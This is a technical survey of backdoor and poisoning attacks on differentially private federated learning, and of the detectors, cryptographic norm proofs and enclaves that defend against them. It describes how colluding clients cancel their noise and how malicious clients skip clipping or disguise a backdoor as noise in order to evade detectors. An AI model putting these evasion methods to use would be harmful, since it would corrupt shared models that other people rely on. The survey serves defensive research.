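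Differences between honest clients' data also help hide malicious updates, because they make the honest updates look less like a group, just as noise makes the malicious ones harder to recognise as a group. At $\varepsilon = 5$, FLAME kept 2% of the noisy malicious updates when every client held a similar mix of digits, but 37% when half of each client's images came from one digit. FreqFed kept 2% and 7% in the same two settings.

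Noise at a given $\varepsilon$ hides malicious updates better in some tasks than in others. On tweets from Sentiment140, FLAME removed 99% of the noisy malicious updates even at $\varepsilon = 1$, while Krum and FreqFed kept nearly all of them and discarded more than half of the honest ones. The model for this task is mostly a table of word embeddings and was only about 60% accurate.

### Clients that work together

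In these tests, an attacker acting alone can send either a strong update without noise, which some detectors catch, or a noisy one, which is harder to detect but plants a weaker backdoor. Colluding clients can plant a strong backdoor and still be hard to detect. *Your Privacy My Cloak* reports an average attack success rate, across the six detectors and four datasets, of 90.3% for colluding clients, 57.5% for attackers that add ordinary privacy noise, and 51.9% for attackers that add none.

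With detectors in use, attackers therefore did slightly better on average by following the privacy rules than by breaking them. Results varied widely around the two lower averages, with standard deviations of 39 and 47 percentage points. The attack typically worked either almost completely or hardly at all, depending on the detector and the data.

Collusion also failed in several settings. On the digits at $\varepsilon = 10$, there was too little noise to hide the colluders' updates. Krum, FLAME and FreqFed each kept fewer than one in ten of them, and the attack success rate fell to 11–14%. Lowering the clipping bound from 10 to 1 had a similar effect, because the noise in DP-SGD is proportional to the bound. With the lower bound, the same three detectors held the attack success rate to 17–19%, but the model's accuracy was only about 60–67%.

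Two colluders did much worse than four. On the digits, MESAS kept only 5% of the pair's updates, and the backdoor worked on 4% of test inputs. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, there was plenty of noise, but the model became useless. Its accuracy on the digits under the collusion attack was 11% to 22%, where guessing gives 10%.

The attack also needs enough malicious clients in the same round. When the server drew clients at random and 5% of all clients were malicious, only half of the rounds included at least two malicious clients. The attack success rate on the digits then ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the detector, and was 38% without a detector. If the server picks 1,000 of a million phones, an attacker must control about 2,000 of them to expect two in a round.

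### What the countermeasures cost

Several countermeasures weaken the collusion attack, but each has a drawback. For example, the server could discard a random share of the updates in every round, but in a test at $\varepsilon = 1$, this reduced ordinary accuracy more than it reduced the attack success rate.

Another possible defense is a deadline for submitting updates, since colluders need time to coordinate. *Your Privacy My Cloak* estimates that an honest client with a fast connection needs about 5.2 seconds to train and 0.72 seconds to communicate, while a colluder needs about twice the communication time. A cutoff near six seconds could separate them, but only if every client has the same hardware and connection. Real phones vary, so the cutoff would mostly exclude people with slow phones.

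Adding central noise after aggregation had the clearest effect on the attack, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy the most. The attack success rate fell from 99.91% to 42.45%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%. The server added this noise on top of the noise already in the honest clients' updates.

Relaxing the privacy guarantee to $\varepsilon = 10$ made some detectors work again, but it also weakens the protection that clients who distrust the server wanted from local noise. Reversing a detector, so that the server keeps the updates it would have rejected, is unreliable too. Krum, FLAME and FreqFed often kept more of the colluders' updates than of the honest ones, but on differently distributed tweets FLAME began to identify the colluders correctly, and reversing it would have let their updates through.

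### When the honest updates are the outliers

Much heavier noise can reverse a detector's basic assumption. In *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Qi, Wang and Huang (2024) tested 100 clients, 15 of them malicious, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. Each client clipped its whole update and added noise before sending it. A noisy update was typically about 100 times as long as the original.

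Leaving out the noise raised the attackers' success rate on the digits only from 14.5% to 17.1%. The other 85% of clients still added theirs, so the noise on the average fell only to $\sqrt{0.85}$, or 92%, of its former level. That much noise drowns out a malicious update of ordinary size. Qi and colleagues therefore let the attackers send noiseless updates with the same norm as the honest clients' noisy ones. With plain averaging, the attack success rate rose to at least 98% on all three datasets.

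Robust aggregation helped little and sometimes made things worse. Honest updates were mostly noise, so they pointed in random directions, while malicious updates resembled one another. This made the honest updates the outliers. The table lists ordinary accuracy first, then attack success rate.

| Server's rule | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92% / 100% | 50% / 98% | 10% / 100% |
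| Median of each parameter | 79% / 18% | 29% / 62% | 10% / 100% |
| Krum | 10% / 83% | 5% / 100% | 10% / 33% |
| Clipping by the server | 86% / 67% | 47% / 91% | 10% / 100% |
| Detector designed for noisy updates | 97% / 0.4% | 77% / 2.5% | 33% / 1.6% |
| Perfect removal of malicious updates | 98% / 0.2% | 79% / 2.7% | 37% / 4.5% |

The median did offer real protection on the digits, but it reduced accuracy. Krum failed partly because it passes on only one client's update, so the noise in that update never averages out with the noise in the others. This would happen even without an attack. Theoretical work also proves that robust averaging gets worse when clients add noise.

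The CIFAR-10 column should be read with caution because an accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes means the model gives the same answer to every picture, as Qi and colleagues point out. If that answer is the one the attacker chose, the attack success rate is 100%, but this is a ruined model, not a backdoor in the usual sense, and any server with a few test pictures would notice. The attack also lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 78% to 50%.

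The paper's detector scores each update by the absolute value of the average of its numbers. Independent noise mostly cancels in this average, whereas a lengthened malicious update usually has an average well away from zero. The server sorts the scores into two groups and discards the updates in the higher-scoring group. This reduced the attack success rate to between 0.4% and 2.5%, close to what removing exactly the malicious updates would achieve.

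This result holds for attackers that don't know about the test. The score is a single number, and a malicious client that knew the rule could take it into account. The server always forms two groups, so it would discard some honest updates even when nobody attacks. A related approach tests whether the whole upload is consistent with the known noise distribution. That test is harder to satisfy than a condition on one average.

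### The case that detection survives

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* They trained models on MNIST and, to detect cyberattacks, on two network traffic datasets. The ten clients had similar data. Up to three were malicious, and they did not collude. The malicious clients either mislabeled their training data or reversed the signs of their model's parameters. Each client added Gaussian noise before sending its update.

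In one of their methods, the server tests each new combined model on secret test data, instead of examining individual updates, and raises an alarm if the error rate jumps. Over 100 training runs, this alarm was right 96.5–98.5% of the time on the digits, 98.5% on one traffic collection and 87.5–90.5% on the other. Averaging reduces the clients' noise before the test, and the method would also work with secure aggregation. But it can only detect attacks that visibly lower accuracy, such as reversing the signs, which cut accuracy on the first traffic collection from 91% to 63%. Aggarwal and colleagues leave backdoors and unevenly distributed data to future work.

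To find out which clients are responsible, the server measures how far each update is from the average, sorts the distances into two groups and treats the smaller group as malicious. Here the noise did have an effect. When $\varepsilon$ fell from 10 to 0.1, the gap between malicious and honest clients shrank by 48% on one traffic collection and 81% on the other. The gap in error rates that triggers the alarm shrank by 33% and 41%. The 100-run test of whether the server could name the right clients used as little noise as possible, so it provides little evidence about strong privacy. (Three of the five authors work at Nokia, which has patents on the algorithms, as the paper discloses.)

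### Does a larger model make detection easier?

Aggarwal and colleagues also argue mathematically that noise matters less in larger models. Their score for each client is the distance between its update and the average update, divided by the number of parameters $d$. With noise of $\tau$ per parameter, the expected square of the noise's contribution to the score is roughly $\tau^2/d$, which shrinks as $d$ grows.

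However, dividing by $d$ also shrinks the attacker's part of the score. Without the division, a malicious deviation of length $L$ adds $L^2$ to the squared distance. The noise adds about $d\tau^2$ to every client's squared distance, which doesn't hide the attacker, but this amount varies between clients by about $\tau^2\sqrt{2d}$. For fixed $L$ and $\tau$, the variation grows with $d$ while the attacker's $L^2$ stays the same, so detection gets harder, as in the cosine calculation.

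The argument can work if the attacker changes every parameter by about the same amount in small and large models. Then $L^2$ grows in proportion to $d$, faster than the variation. This could describe the sign-reversal attack, and the paper's clipping rule permits such changes because it caps each parameter separately. But under that rule the longest possible update also grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so the same privacy guarantee requires $\tau$ to grow at the same rate. The scaling result keeps $\tau$ fixed, so it compares models that have equal noise per parameter but unequal privacy.

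The supporting experiment doesn't answer the question either. It trained four networks, with 13,600 to 1.38 million parameters, on digits with some 1s labelled as 7s. The larger networks were more accurate, which means they learned better despite the noise and false labels, but accuracy doesn't measure how well a server could identify the client responsible.

### A detector that rejects almost everything

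A high detection rate can also be misleading if it is reported without saying how much honest data the detector rejects. *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Alonso and Alishahi, 2024) used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. An autoencoder trained on normal inputs usually reconstructs unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can signal an attack.

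With $\varepsilon$ at or below 1, their method caught 77.7% of poisoned inputs but also rejected 83.6% of clean ones. It let through 22% of the poisoned inputs and 16% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. With $\varepsilon$ at or above 5, it caught 95.7% of poisoned inputs and rejected 41.0% of clean ones.

The improvement reflects both the noise level and a change in how the method judged images. At low $\varepsilon$, it judged them in batches of 200 and discarded the whole batch if anything looked wrong, while at high $\varepsilon$ it judged them one at a time. Despite the paper's title, the inputs were MNIST images with slightly altered pixels, not model updates. The experiment shows how noise can ruin a reconstruction-based detector, but it doesn't measure how well such a detector would identify malicious clients.

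### Why the results differ

The studies use the same symbol, $\varepsilon$, for very different amounts of noise. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their noise as strong, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, yet their private digit model reached 91.8% accuracy, against 92.1% without noise. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, accuracy on the same digits stayed below 28% in every test at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, although more clients took part. The length of the noise relative to the update would be a better basis for comparison than $\varepsilon$, but only Qi and colleagues report something close to it.

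That length also helps explain why studies disagree about attackers that skip the noise. These attackers succeeded almost 100% of the time in *Your Privacy My Cloak* with no detector, but 17% of the time on the same digits in the tests by Qi and colleagues. An ordinary malicious update can still dominate when sample-level noise is averaged over 500 images, but not when every honest update is 100 times its original length.

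The attacks also differ, and a detector can establish what is normal much more easily from ten clients with similar data than from 30 clients with different data.

All of these studies used small tasks, and the private models often performed poorly even on those. *Your Privacy My Cloak* had to raise $\varepsilon$ to 20 to keep its CIFAR models usable, and its CIFAR-10 model still reached only about 19–36% accuracy in the reported ablations. None of the studies had more than 120 clients, and the largest networks with a known size had about 11 million parameters.

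Malicious clients could be harder or easier to detect in larger systems. If the noise per parameter stays the same relative to the length of the update, they are harder to detect in a larger model, because the threshold $d^{-1/4}$ falls from 0.032 at a million parameters to 0.006 at a billion. But at the same noise multiplier, a hospital with 50,000 records instead of 500 would need only a hundredth of the sample-level noise per parameter, and its updates would be much easier to compare.

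## When malicious clients skip the clipping or the noise

Under distributed differential privacy, the server sees only the noisy sum of the updates, so it can't tell whether a client clipped its update or added its share of the noise. An attacker who controls a client device's software can skip either step. Skipping the clipping gives the attacker more influence over the model, while leaving out the noise mostly weakens other clients' privacy.

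### How clients produce a noisy sum

Secure aggregation works on whole numbers in a fixed range, while an update consists of numbers with decimals. In the system that Kairouz and colleagues designed, a client converts and protects its update in five steps:

1. It clips the update to length $S$.
2. It rotates the update, using a random rotation that all clients and the server share. The rotation keeps the length but spreads it over all $d$ coordinates, so no single number is likely to exceed the range.
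3. It rescales the coordinates and rounds each one up or down at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, which makes the result correct on average. If rounding makes the whole vector too long, the client rounds again.
4. It adds whole-number noise with a standard deviation equivalent to $\sigma S/\sqrt{m}$ per coordinate.
5. It reduces the results to the fixed range, adds its masks and sends them.

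The masks cancel when the server adds the contributions. The server then reverses the scaling and the rotation, which leaves the sum of the clipped updates plus noise of about $\sigma S$ per coordinate. With 16 bits per number, the result was nearly as accurate as when a trusted central server adds the noise.

The noise in step 4 follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The sum of two such values isn't exactly discrete Gaussian, which complicates the privacy proof. Kairouz and colleagues show that the difference is negligible. If both values have a variance of 3, the probability of any outcome differs by less than one part in a trillion.

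*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) avoids the problem by using Skellam noise. A Skellam value is the difference between two independent Poisson counts, and the sum of independent Skellam values is also a Skellam value. If each of $m$ clients adds Skellam noise with $1/m$ of the intended variance, the total is therefore Skellam noise with exactly that variance. This noise performed as well as ordinary Gaussian noise in tests on handwritten characters, Shakespeare's plays and questions from a programming forum.

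### A client that skips the clipping

If a malicious client skips the clipping in step 1, nothing later in the protocol shortens its update. The only remaining limit on the update's size is the range of numbers that secure aggregation can represent.

In the usual setup without privacy noise, each client scales its values to fit within $1/m$ of the range, so the total can't overflow. A malicious client can use the whole range, which gives it up to $m$ times the permitted weight in every coordinate.

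With noise, the designers fit the range to the noisy sum. Agarwal and colleagues make it cover a few standard deviations on either side, and they estimate the variance per coordinate as at most

$$\frac{S^2m^2}{d} + \sigma^2S^2$$

plus a small term for rounding. As an illustration, take $m = 1{,}000$ clients, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters and $\sigma = 1$. Both terms equal $S^2$, so the standard deviation is about $1.4S$, and a range of four standard deviations extends to about $5.7S$ on either side.

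Suppose one client sends an update of length $2{,}000S$. After the rotation, this adds about $2S$ to a typical coordinate, and only about 2% of the coordinates overflow. The client moves the model twice as far as all 1,000 clients could by sending full-length clipped updates in the same direction. Using more bits per number makes the rounding finer but doesn't narrow this range.

When a client skips clipping, the limit of $S/m$ on each client's influence no longer holds, and neither do the certificates that depend on it. The attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which one client multiplied its update by 100, would therefore be possible again. Other clients keep their privacy, because an overlong update doesn't remove any noise from the sum.

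### Clients that leave out the noise

If $a$ of the $m$ clients add no noise, the standard deviation of the noise on the sum falls from $\sigma S$ to

$$\sigma S\sqrt{1 - \frac{a}{m}}$$

When 10% of the clients leave out their share of the noise, the total noise keeps about 95% of its standard deviation. This reduction makes little difference to a backdoor, but it gives every honest client a weaker privacy guarantee than the stated $\varepsilon$. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) analyzes the case where half of the clients add no noise, which halves the variance and doubles the bound on privacy loss. The paper assumes an honest majority and treats the weaker guarantee as acceptable.

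*Distributed HDMM* (2025), which presents a protocol for private statistics, states that clients who reduce or omit their noise can make the result incorrect but don't harm the confidentiality of honest clients' inputs. This seems to contradict the previous paper only because the two describe different protections. Secure aggregation still hides each input, but the sum that the server learns contains less noise than the privacy guarantee assumes.

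A malicious client can also add its noise correctly and then tell the server what it added, so the server can subtract it. For this reason, the privacy theorem of Kairouz and colleagues counts only the noise from trustworthy clients. They describe the guarantee as degrading gracefully as the share of malicious clients grows, which is consistent with the square root in the formula when that share is small.

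Colluding clients can use a subtler method, as in the collusion attack from *Your Privacy My Cloak* that defeated many detectors. Each colluder draws ordinary Gaussian noise, then subtracts the group's average noise from its own. Each client's noise is still Gaussian, but the group's noise sums to exactly zero. In a group of four, each client's noise has 87% of the usual standard deviation. With only two colluders, the noise vectors are exact opposites, which makes the pair easier to spot.

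Under secure aggregation, colluders don't need this disguise, since nobody can inspect their individual updates. But the trick shows that checking each client's noise separately can't guarantee the total noise, because the noise also has to be independent from one client to the next.

### Adding extra noise in advance

The simplest remedy is for every client to add more than its share of noise. If up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients might add none, each client multiplies the standard deviation of its noise by $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$.

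| Clients that add no noise | Noise left without a remedy | Extra noise needed from each client |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1.05 times the normal share |
| One third | 82% | 1.22 times |
| Half | 71% | 1.41 times |
| 90% | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 99.9% | 3% | 32 times |

If every client is honest, the sum has too much noise by the same factor, which reduces accuracy. The loss is small if the extra noise only has to guard against a few malicious clients. Adding 5% more noise compensates for one dishonest client in ten, and the server doesn't have to identify the dishonest clients.

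The last row matters because a dishonest server could invent clients, which is called a Sybil attack. If it ran 999 of the 1,000 clients in a round, it could subtract their known contributions and see the one real update with only 3% of the intended noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists Sybil attacks among the weaknesses of cryptographic aggregation. To withstand this attack, each client would have to add the full $\sigma S$ of noise itself, which amounts to local differential privacy.

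Clients that drop out, for example because a phone loses its connection, also leave the sum with less noise. *Dordis* (2022) compensates for this while limiting the excess noise in the sum. Each client adds surplus noise in several pieces, which it generates from random seeds. Once the server knows how many clients have dropped out, it obtains the seeds for the pieces it doesn't need and subtracts those pieces. The sum keeps at least the target noise level as long as no more than a preset number of clients collude with the server. But the extra noise that allows for colluding clients has to stay in the sum, because the server can't identify those clients.

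Extra noise protects privacy but does nothing about missing clipping. An update of length $2{,}000S$ remains effective against 5% more noise.

### Checking before or after the noise

To restore the clipping bound, the server needs proof that each update's norm is within it. A cryptographic proof can show this without revealing the update, but its usefulness depends on whether it covers the update before or after the client adds noise.

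Before the noise, an honest update has length at most $S$, apart from a small increase due to rounding. After the noise, it's much longer. The following is an illustrative calculation with the same values as before, $\sigma = 1$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000{,}000$. Each client adds noise of about $0.032S$ per coordinate, and over a million coordinates this noise has a length of

$$\sigma S\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \approx 31.6S$$

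A check on the noisy update must accept vectors of this length, or it would reject every honest client. A malicious client can leave out its noise and send a backdoor update of the same length, which gives it about 32 times the influence that clipping permits. Thirty-two such clients could move the model as far as all 1,000 clients sending full-length clipped updates in one direction. In the group-privacy calculation, each would count as 32 clients, so a certificate that covers four clients wouldn't cover even one that skips the noise this way.

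The allowance shrinks with more clients per round and grows with model size, as the next table shows for $\sigma = 1$. The first and third rows use round sizes that Agarwal and colleagues report for Google's word-prediction models, which were up to 500 clients for models trained without differential privacy and 20,000 for one trained with it.

| Clients per round | Parameters | Length of one client's noise |
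|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 million | $44.7S$ |
| 1,000 | 1 million | $31.6S$ |
| 20,000 | 1 million | $7.1S$ |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | $1{,}000S$ |

Limiting each coordinate separately doesn't help much. The largest of a million noise values in the example is typically about $0.15S$, so the limit can't be lower than that. The rotation spreads a malicious update of length $31.6S$ so evenly that it adds only about $0.03S$ to a typical coordinate, even if the attack targets only the few parameters that belong to one rare word.

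Checking the update before noise is added avoids this slack, but a malicious client that chooses its own noise could declare an update of zero, prove that zero is within the bound, and send its backdoor as "noise". The check therefore restores the bound $S$ only if someone else adds the noise or the client proves that it generated the noise properly.

These proofs work on whole numbers, so updates must be rounded, which also loosens the limit on their length. Under Kairouz and colleagues' formula, rounding can lengthen an update in the example by about 0.4% with 16 bits per number and about 71% with 12 bits. Using fewer bits saves bandwidth but requires the system to accept longer updates.

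### Proving that an update is short

In a zero-knowledge proof, a client convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (2021) uses such proofs to limit the length of updates. Each client sends a commitment to every parameter of its update, which fixes the value but keeps it hidden. The client then proves that each value lies within a permitted range and that the sum of the squared values is below a set limit.

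*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check on clients' updates and removes those that fail. With 100 clients, 10% of them poisoning the training, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per iteration. But the clients share the work of verification, so the amount of data they exchange grows with the square of the number of clients.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduces communication by having each client commit to its whole vector with a single 256-bit value. The paper compares how much data each client sends in a round with about 262,000 parameters and 1,000 clients, up to 5% of whom may be malicious. The comparison uses a limit on each parameter instead of on the vector's Euclidean length.

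| Protocol | Data per client |
|---|---|
| No encryption and no check | 0.7 MB |
| Secure aggregation without a check | 1.03 MB |
| ACORN-detect | 1.03 MB |
| ACORN-robust | 1.35 MB |
| RoFL | more than 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) |

ACORN-detect adds almost no overhead to secure aggregation, but it aborts the round when it detects an invalid update, so a single malicious client could stop training by cheating every time it takes part. ACORN-robust instead identifies and excludes the cheaters. Its security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, and its communication rises to 14 MB per client if up to a third of the clients may be malicious.

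ACORN-detect could also be too slow on phones. A standard laptop takes up to 80 seconds to run it on a vector of 250,000 numbers, and a model with a million parameters would take roughly four times as long.

Checking only a random sample of the parameters would be faster but unsafe, as Bell and colleagues point out about an earlier protocol. An attacker can corrupt a model by making large changes to a few parameters. If the attacker alters one parameter out of a million and the server checks 1,000 at random, the server has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

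### Using two servers

Using two servers can reduce the computing resources needed for the proof. The client splits its update into two vectors that each look random and add up to the update, and sends one to each server. Neither server learns anything about the update unless they work together. Companies use this approach to collect statistics, and it is the basis for a draft internet standard.

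The servers need to check the sum of the squared values, but they calculate modulo a fixed number, so a large sum can wrap around and look small. Modulo 101, for example, the squared values of the vector (10, 1) sum to 100 + 1 = 101, which counts as zero. Earlier systems prevented this by having the client send every bit of every value separately, which increased communication by more than 1,500%.

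*PINE* (Rothblum et al., 2023) uses a random test instead. The servers multiply each value in the vector by a randomly chosen −1, 0 or 1 and add up the results. The total is almost always small if the vector is within the bound, and likely to be large if the vector is long enough to wrap around. Repeating the test makes a mistake extremely unlikely.

This method enforces the exact bound and adds 22% to the communication for 10,000 parameters but only 0.49% for a million. Exactness matters because Rothblum and colleagues report that an earlier low-overhead protocol might accept vectors 50 times as long as the bound. In the running example, that would leave even more room for a malicious signal than a check on the noisy update would.

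None of these length checks can show whether noise is random, because a backdoor and a noise vector can have the same length. The checks therefore work best when clients don't add the noise, as in Google's keyboard models. A proof of length would restore the bound $S$ in those models, even the ones that use secure aggregation.

### Moving the noise away from the clients

With several servers, clients don't have to trust any single one to add noise. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) suggests that each server add noise to its own part of the sum. If each server adds enough noise to protect the clients even when all the others collude, the total noise variance grows with the number of servers.

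*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers, each of which adds noise with half of the required variance. If one server subtracts its own noise, the other two still supply the full amount. When all three are honest, the noise's standard deviation is about 22% higher than necessary. Clients add no noise in this design, so a malicious client can't use its noise to hide a backdoor.

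The servers could still cheat by drawing noise from the wrong distribution or by coordinating their noise. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, note that such cheating is hard to expose because the cheater can blame any odd result on chance. They also report their own 2026 result that a hidden backdoor in privacy software can increase the privacy loss without limit. No outside party with realistic computing power can distinguish the backdoored software's output from that of the correct software, so a statistical test of the noise can't rule out this kind of manipulation.

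In their protocol, the servers prove that they generated the noise correctly. An outside verifier, such as the analyst who will use the result, can check the proof without learning the noise. The proofs are 50 to about 4 million times faster than those of a comparable method from 2023, which needed more than 30 minutes to protect a single number at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

However, the new protocol isn't well suited to training large models. Its discrete Laplace noise must scale with the sum of the absolute changes that one client can cause, but clipping limits the Euclidean length. For a million-parameter update clipped to length $S$, that sum can reach $1{,}000S$, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise in every coordinate would have a scale of $1{,}000S$. Earlier work verified the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD, but Sun and He warn that the decimal arithmetic it relies on can cause extra privacy loss.

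In a newer design, described in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026), each client clips its gradient, adds its own noise and a mask, and sends a commitment to the noisy gradient. Several servers use these commitments to check that they combined the gradients correctly. A commitment prevents anyone from changing the client's contribution later, but it doesn't by itself prove that the client clipped the gradient or drew the noise at random.

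### Clipping and noise in trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can make most of these proofs unnecessary. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, whose contents even the server's owner can't read or change. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes how a client can verify which program is running. The enclave produces a report containing a fingerprint of the code, signed with a key that the manufacturer has endorsed. The client checks the report and then sends its update through an encrypted connection.

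If the program in the enclave clips every update and adds the noise to the sum, it doesn't matter if a malicious client skips either step. The enclave receives each update before any noise is added, so it can enforce the bound $S$ without the $31.6S$ of slack for noise. It also adds the full $\sigma S$ of noise once, so a thousand fake clients can't reduce it. The server's operator sees only the noisy result, as under secure aggregation.

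Enclaves can also add noise that is hard to divide among clients, such as DP-FTRL's noise, which is correlated across rounds. Phones that rarely take part would have trouble generating this noise together, but an enclave can store the necessary information between rounds.

In 2024, Eichner and colleagues proposed a system of this kind with published source code, so outsiders can inspect what the enclave does with the data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) presented a prototype design for training large models with it. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), Google has since deployed the technology in its keyboard to discover words missing from the dictionary. Production systems have so far used it mainly for statistics like these, and the guide describes model training as a promising next step.

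The guarantees then depend on the hardware and on the published code. Because clients send their updates to the enclave without noise, an attacker who could read its memory would see exactly what each client sent. If secure aggregation failed under distributed differential privacy, the exposed updates would still contain each client's share of the noise, but that share is too small to give much protection.

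## Limits on robust averaging of noisy updates

In theory, privacy and robustness help each other when a trusted server adds noise after combining the updates, but they conflict when clients add noise beforehand because the server may be curious about their data. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves the conflict and credits the trusted-server result to 2022 work by Georgiev and Hopkins and by Hopkins and others.

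### Why a trusted server can have both

Differential privacy limits how much the result can change when one input changes, and robustness requires roughly the same when several inputs change. Group privacy extends the privacy guarantee to several inputs, so a private procedure is also somewhat robust. Xie and colleagues use this property in their robustness certificates.

Conversely, a robust estimate can be made private with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a trusted curator holds 1,001 salaries and wants to publish a typical one from a fixed list of candidate values. The curator scores each candidate by the number of salaries that would have to change to make it the median. The true median scores 0, and a value 100 places above it in the sorted salaries scores 100. The curator then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon \cdot \text{score}/2}$.

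One person can change any score by at most 1, which makes the choice $\varepsilon$-differentially private. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a value 100 places from the median is still about 150 times less likely to be chosen than the median. Ten false salaries can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{10\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 here.

The curator needs the real salaries to calculate the scores, but a server that receives noisy updates has no comparable data. Suppose 1,000 clients clip their updates to length $S$ and add noise with standard deviation $S$ to each of a million parameters. Each noisy update then lies about $1{,}000S$ from the honest average. If the server takes the median of each parameter and 10% of the clients always report very high values, the median moves to the 56th percentile of the honest values, a shift of about $0.14S$. Over a million parameters,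 these shifts combine to move the result a distance of about $140S$.

Those 100 malicious clients could move a plain average of clipped, noiseless updates by at most $0.2S$. Averaging 1,000 honest noisy updates would leave noise of length $32S$, which shrinks as more clients join. The $140S$ depends only on the malicious share, so it stays the same if that share does.

This example shows a weakness of the median, and another rule might do better. Proving a limit for every rule requires an argument about what the server can learn from the messages.

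### One false answer in randomized response

Randomized response is the simplest form of local privacy. A server wants to know what share of its clients would answer "yes" to a question. Each client reports its true answer with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and the opposite answer otherwise. The reports are closer to an even split than the true answers, so the server has to correct for the noise. It codes a report $y$ as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" and replaces it with

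$$\frac{y - (1-p)}{2p - 1}$$

A reported "yes" then counts as $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ and a "no" as $-1/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Chance of a true report | Weight of a "yes" | Weight of a "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 | −0.05 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.58 | −0.58 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.54 | −1.54 | 4.08 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 | −9.5 | 20.0 |

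The weights make an honest client contribute its true answer on average, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A malicious client that falsely answers "yes" but lets the program randomize its answer also contributes 1 on average. If it bypasses the program and always reports "yes", it contributes 1.58 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 10.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Stronger privacy therefore gives a false report more weight. In a survey of 1,000 people at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 96 such clients would add more than 100 percentage points to the estimated share of "yes" answers.

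A larger survey reduces the random error but not the error from malicious clients. With a million people and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the random error is about one percentage point. If 1% of the clients are malicious, they add 10.5 points. With a hundred million people, the random error falls to 0.1 points, but 1% malicious clients still add 10.5 points.

### A limit on every local protocol

The server could try a more sophisticated analysis than this simple correction. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that it wouldn't help. Their result covers every non-interactive protocol, meaning one in which each client sends a single message and the server can't adapt its questions to earlier answers. If $a$ of $m$ clients are malicious, the error in estimating a share is at least of the order of

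$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{a}{m}\right)$$

The first part is the error that local privacy causes even without an attack, and the second is the error the attack adds. The theorem applies when there are at least 931 clients and at most an eighth of them are malicious. Any protocol then has an error of this size with probability at least 1/78, either without an attack or under some attack. This probability is low, but the proof is meant to establish how the error grows, and randomized response attains the same order of error.

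The proof first reduces all protocols to randomized response. For a yes-or-no question, a user can produce any $\varepsilon$-private message by running randomized response on the true answer and then processing only its output. An attack on randomized response therefore also works against every other protocol.

In this attack, a random set of $a$ clients always reports "yes", without needing to know anyone else's answer. Suppose half of a population would truthfully answer "yes", $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and 1% of the clients attack. About 50.5% of the reports will be "yes". An honest population in which 60% would answer "yes" produces the same percentage, so the server can't tell whether the true share is 50% or 60%.

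Questions with more possible answers can be more vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose a phone maker wants to know how often people type each word in a dictionary of $V$ words. Cheu and colleagues show that malicious clients can distort the estimated distribution about $\sqrt{V}/\varepsilon$ times as much as they could by typing false words, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 words and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 100 times as much, so about 1% of the clients could make the estimated frequencies worthless.

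Some protocols do much worse than this limit requires. If each client sends one noisy bit for every word, the factor grows from $\sqrt{V}$ to $V$, or from 100 to 10,000. A better protocol gives each client a public random sign (plus or minus) for every word, and the client sends only a noisy version of the sign for its own word. A malicious client can then send only one of two messages. If clients draw the signs themselves, the protocol is equally accurate when everyone is honest, but a malicious client can choose all of its signs, and the factor goes back to $V$.

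### From survey answers to model updates

Cheu and colleagues show that the number of parameters $d$ in a model update need not multiply the attacker's influence here. Clipping bounds the Euclidean length of each update, and for averaging such vectors, the best protocols limit the attack's effect to about $a/(\varepsilon m)$ times the bound, again apart from a logarithmic factor. No non-interactive local protocol can do substantially better.

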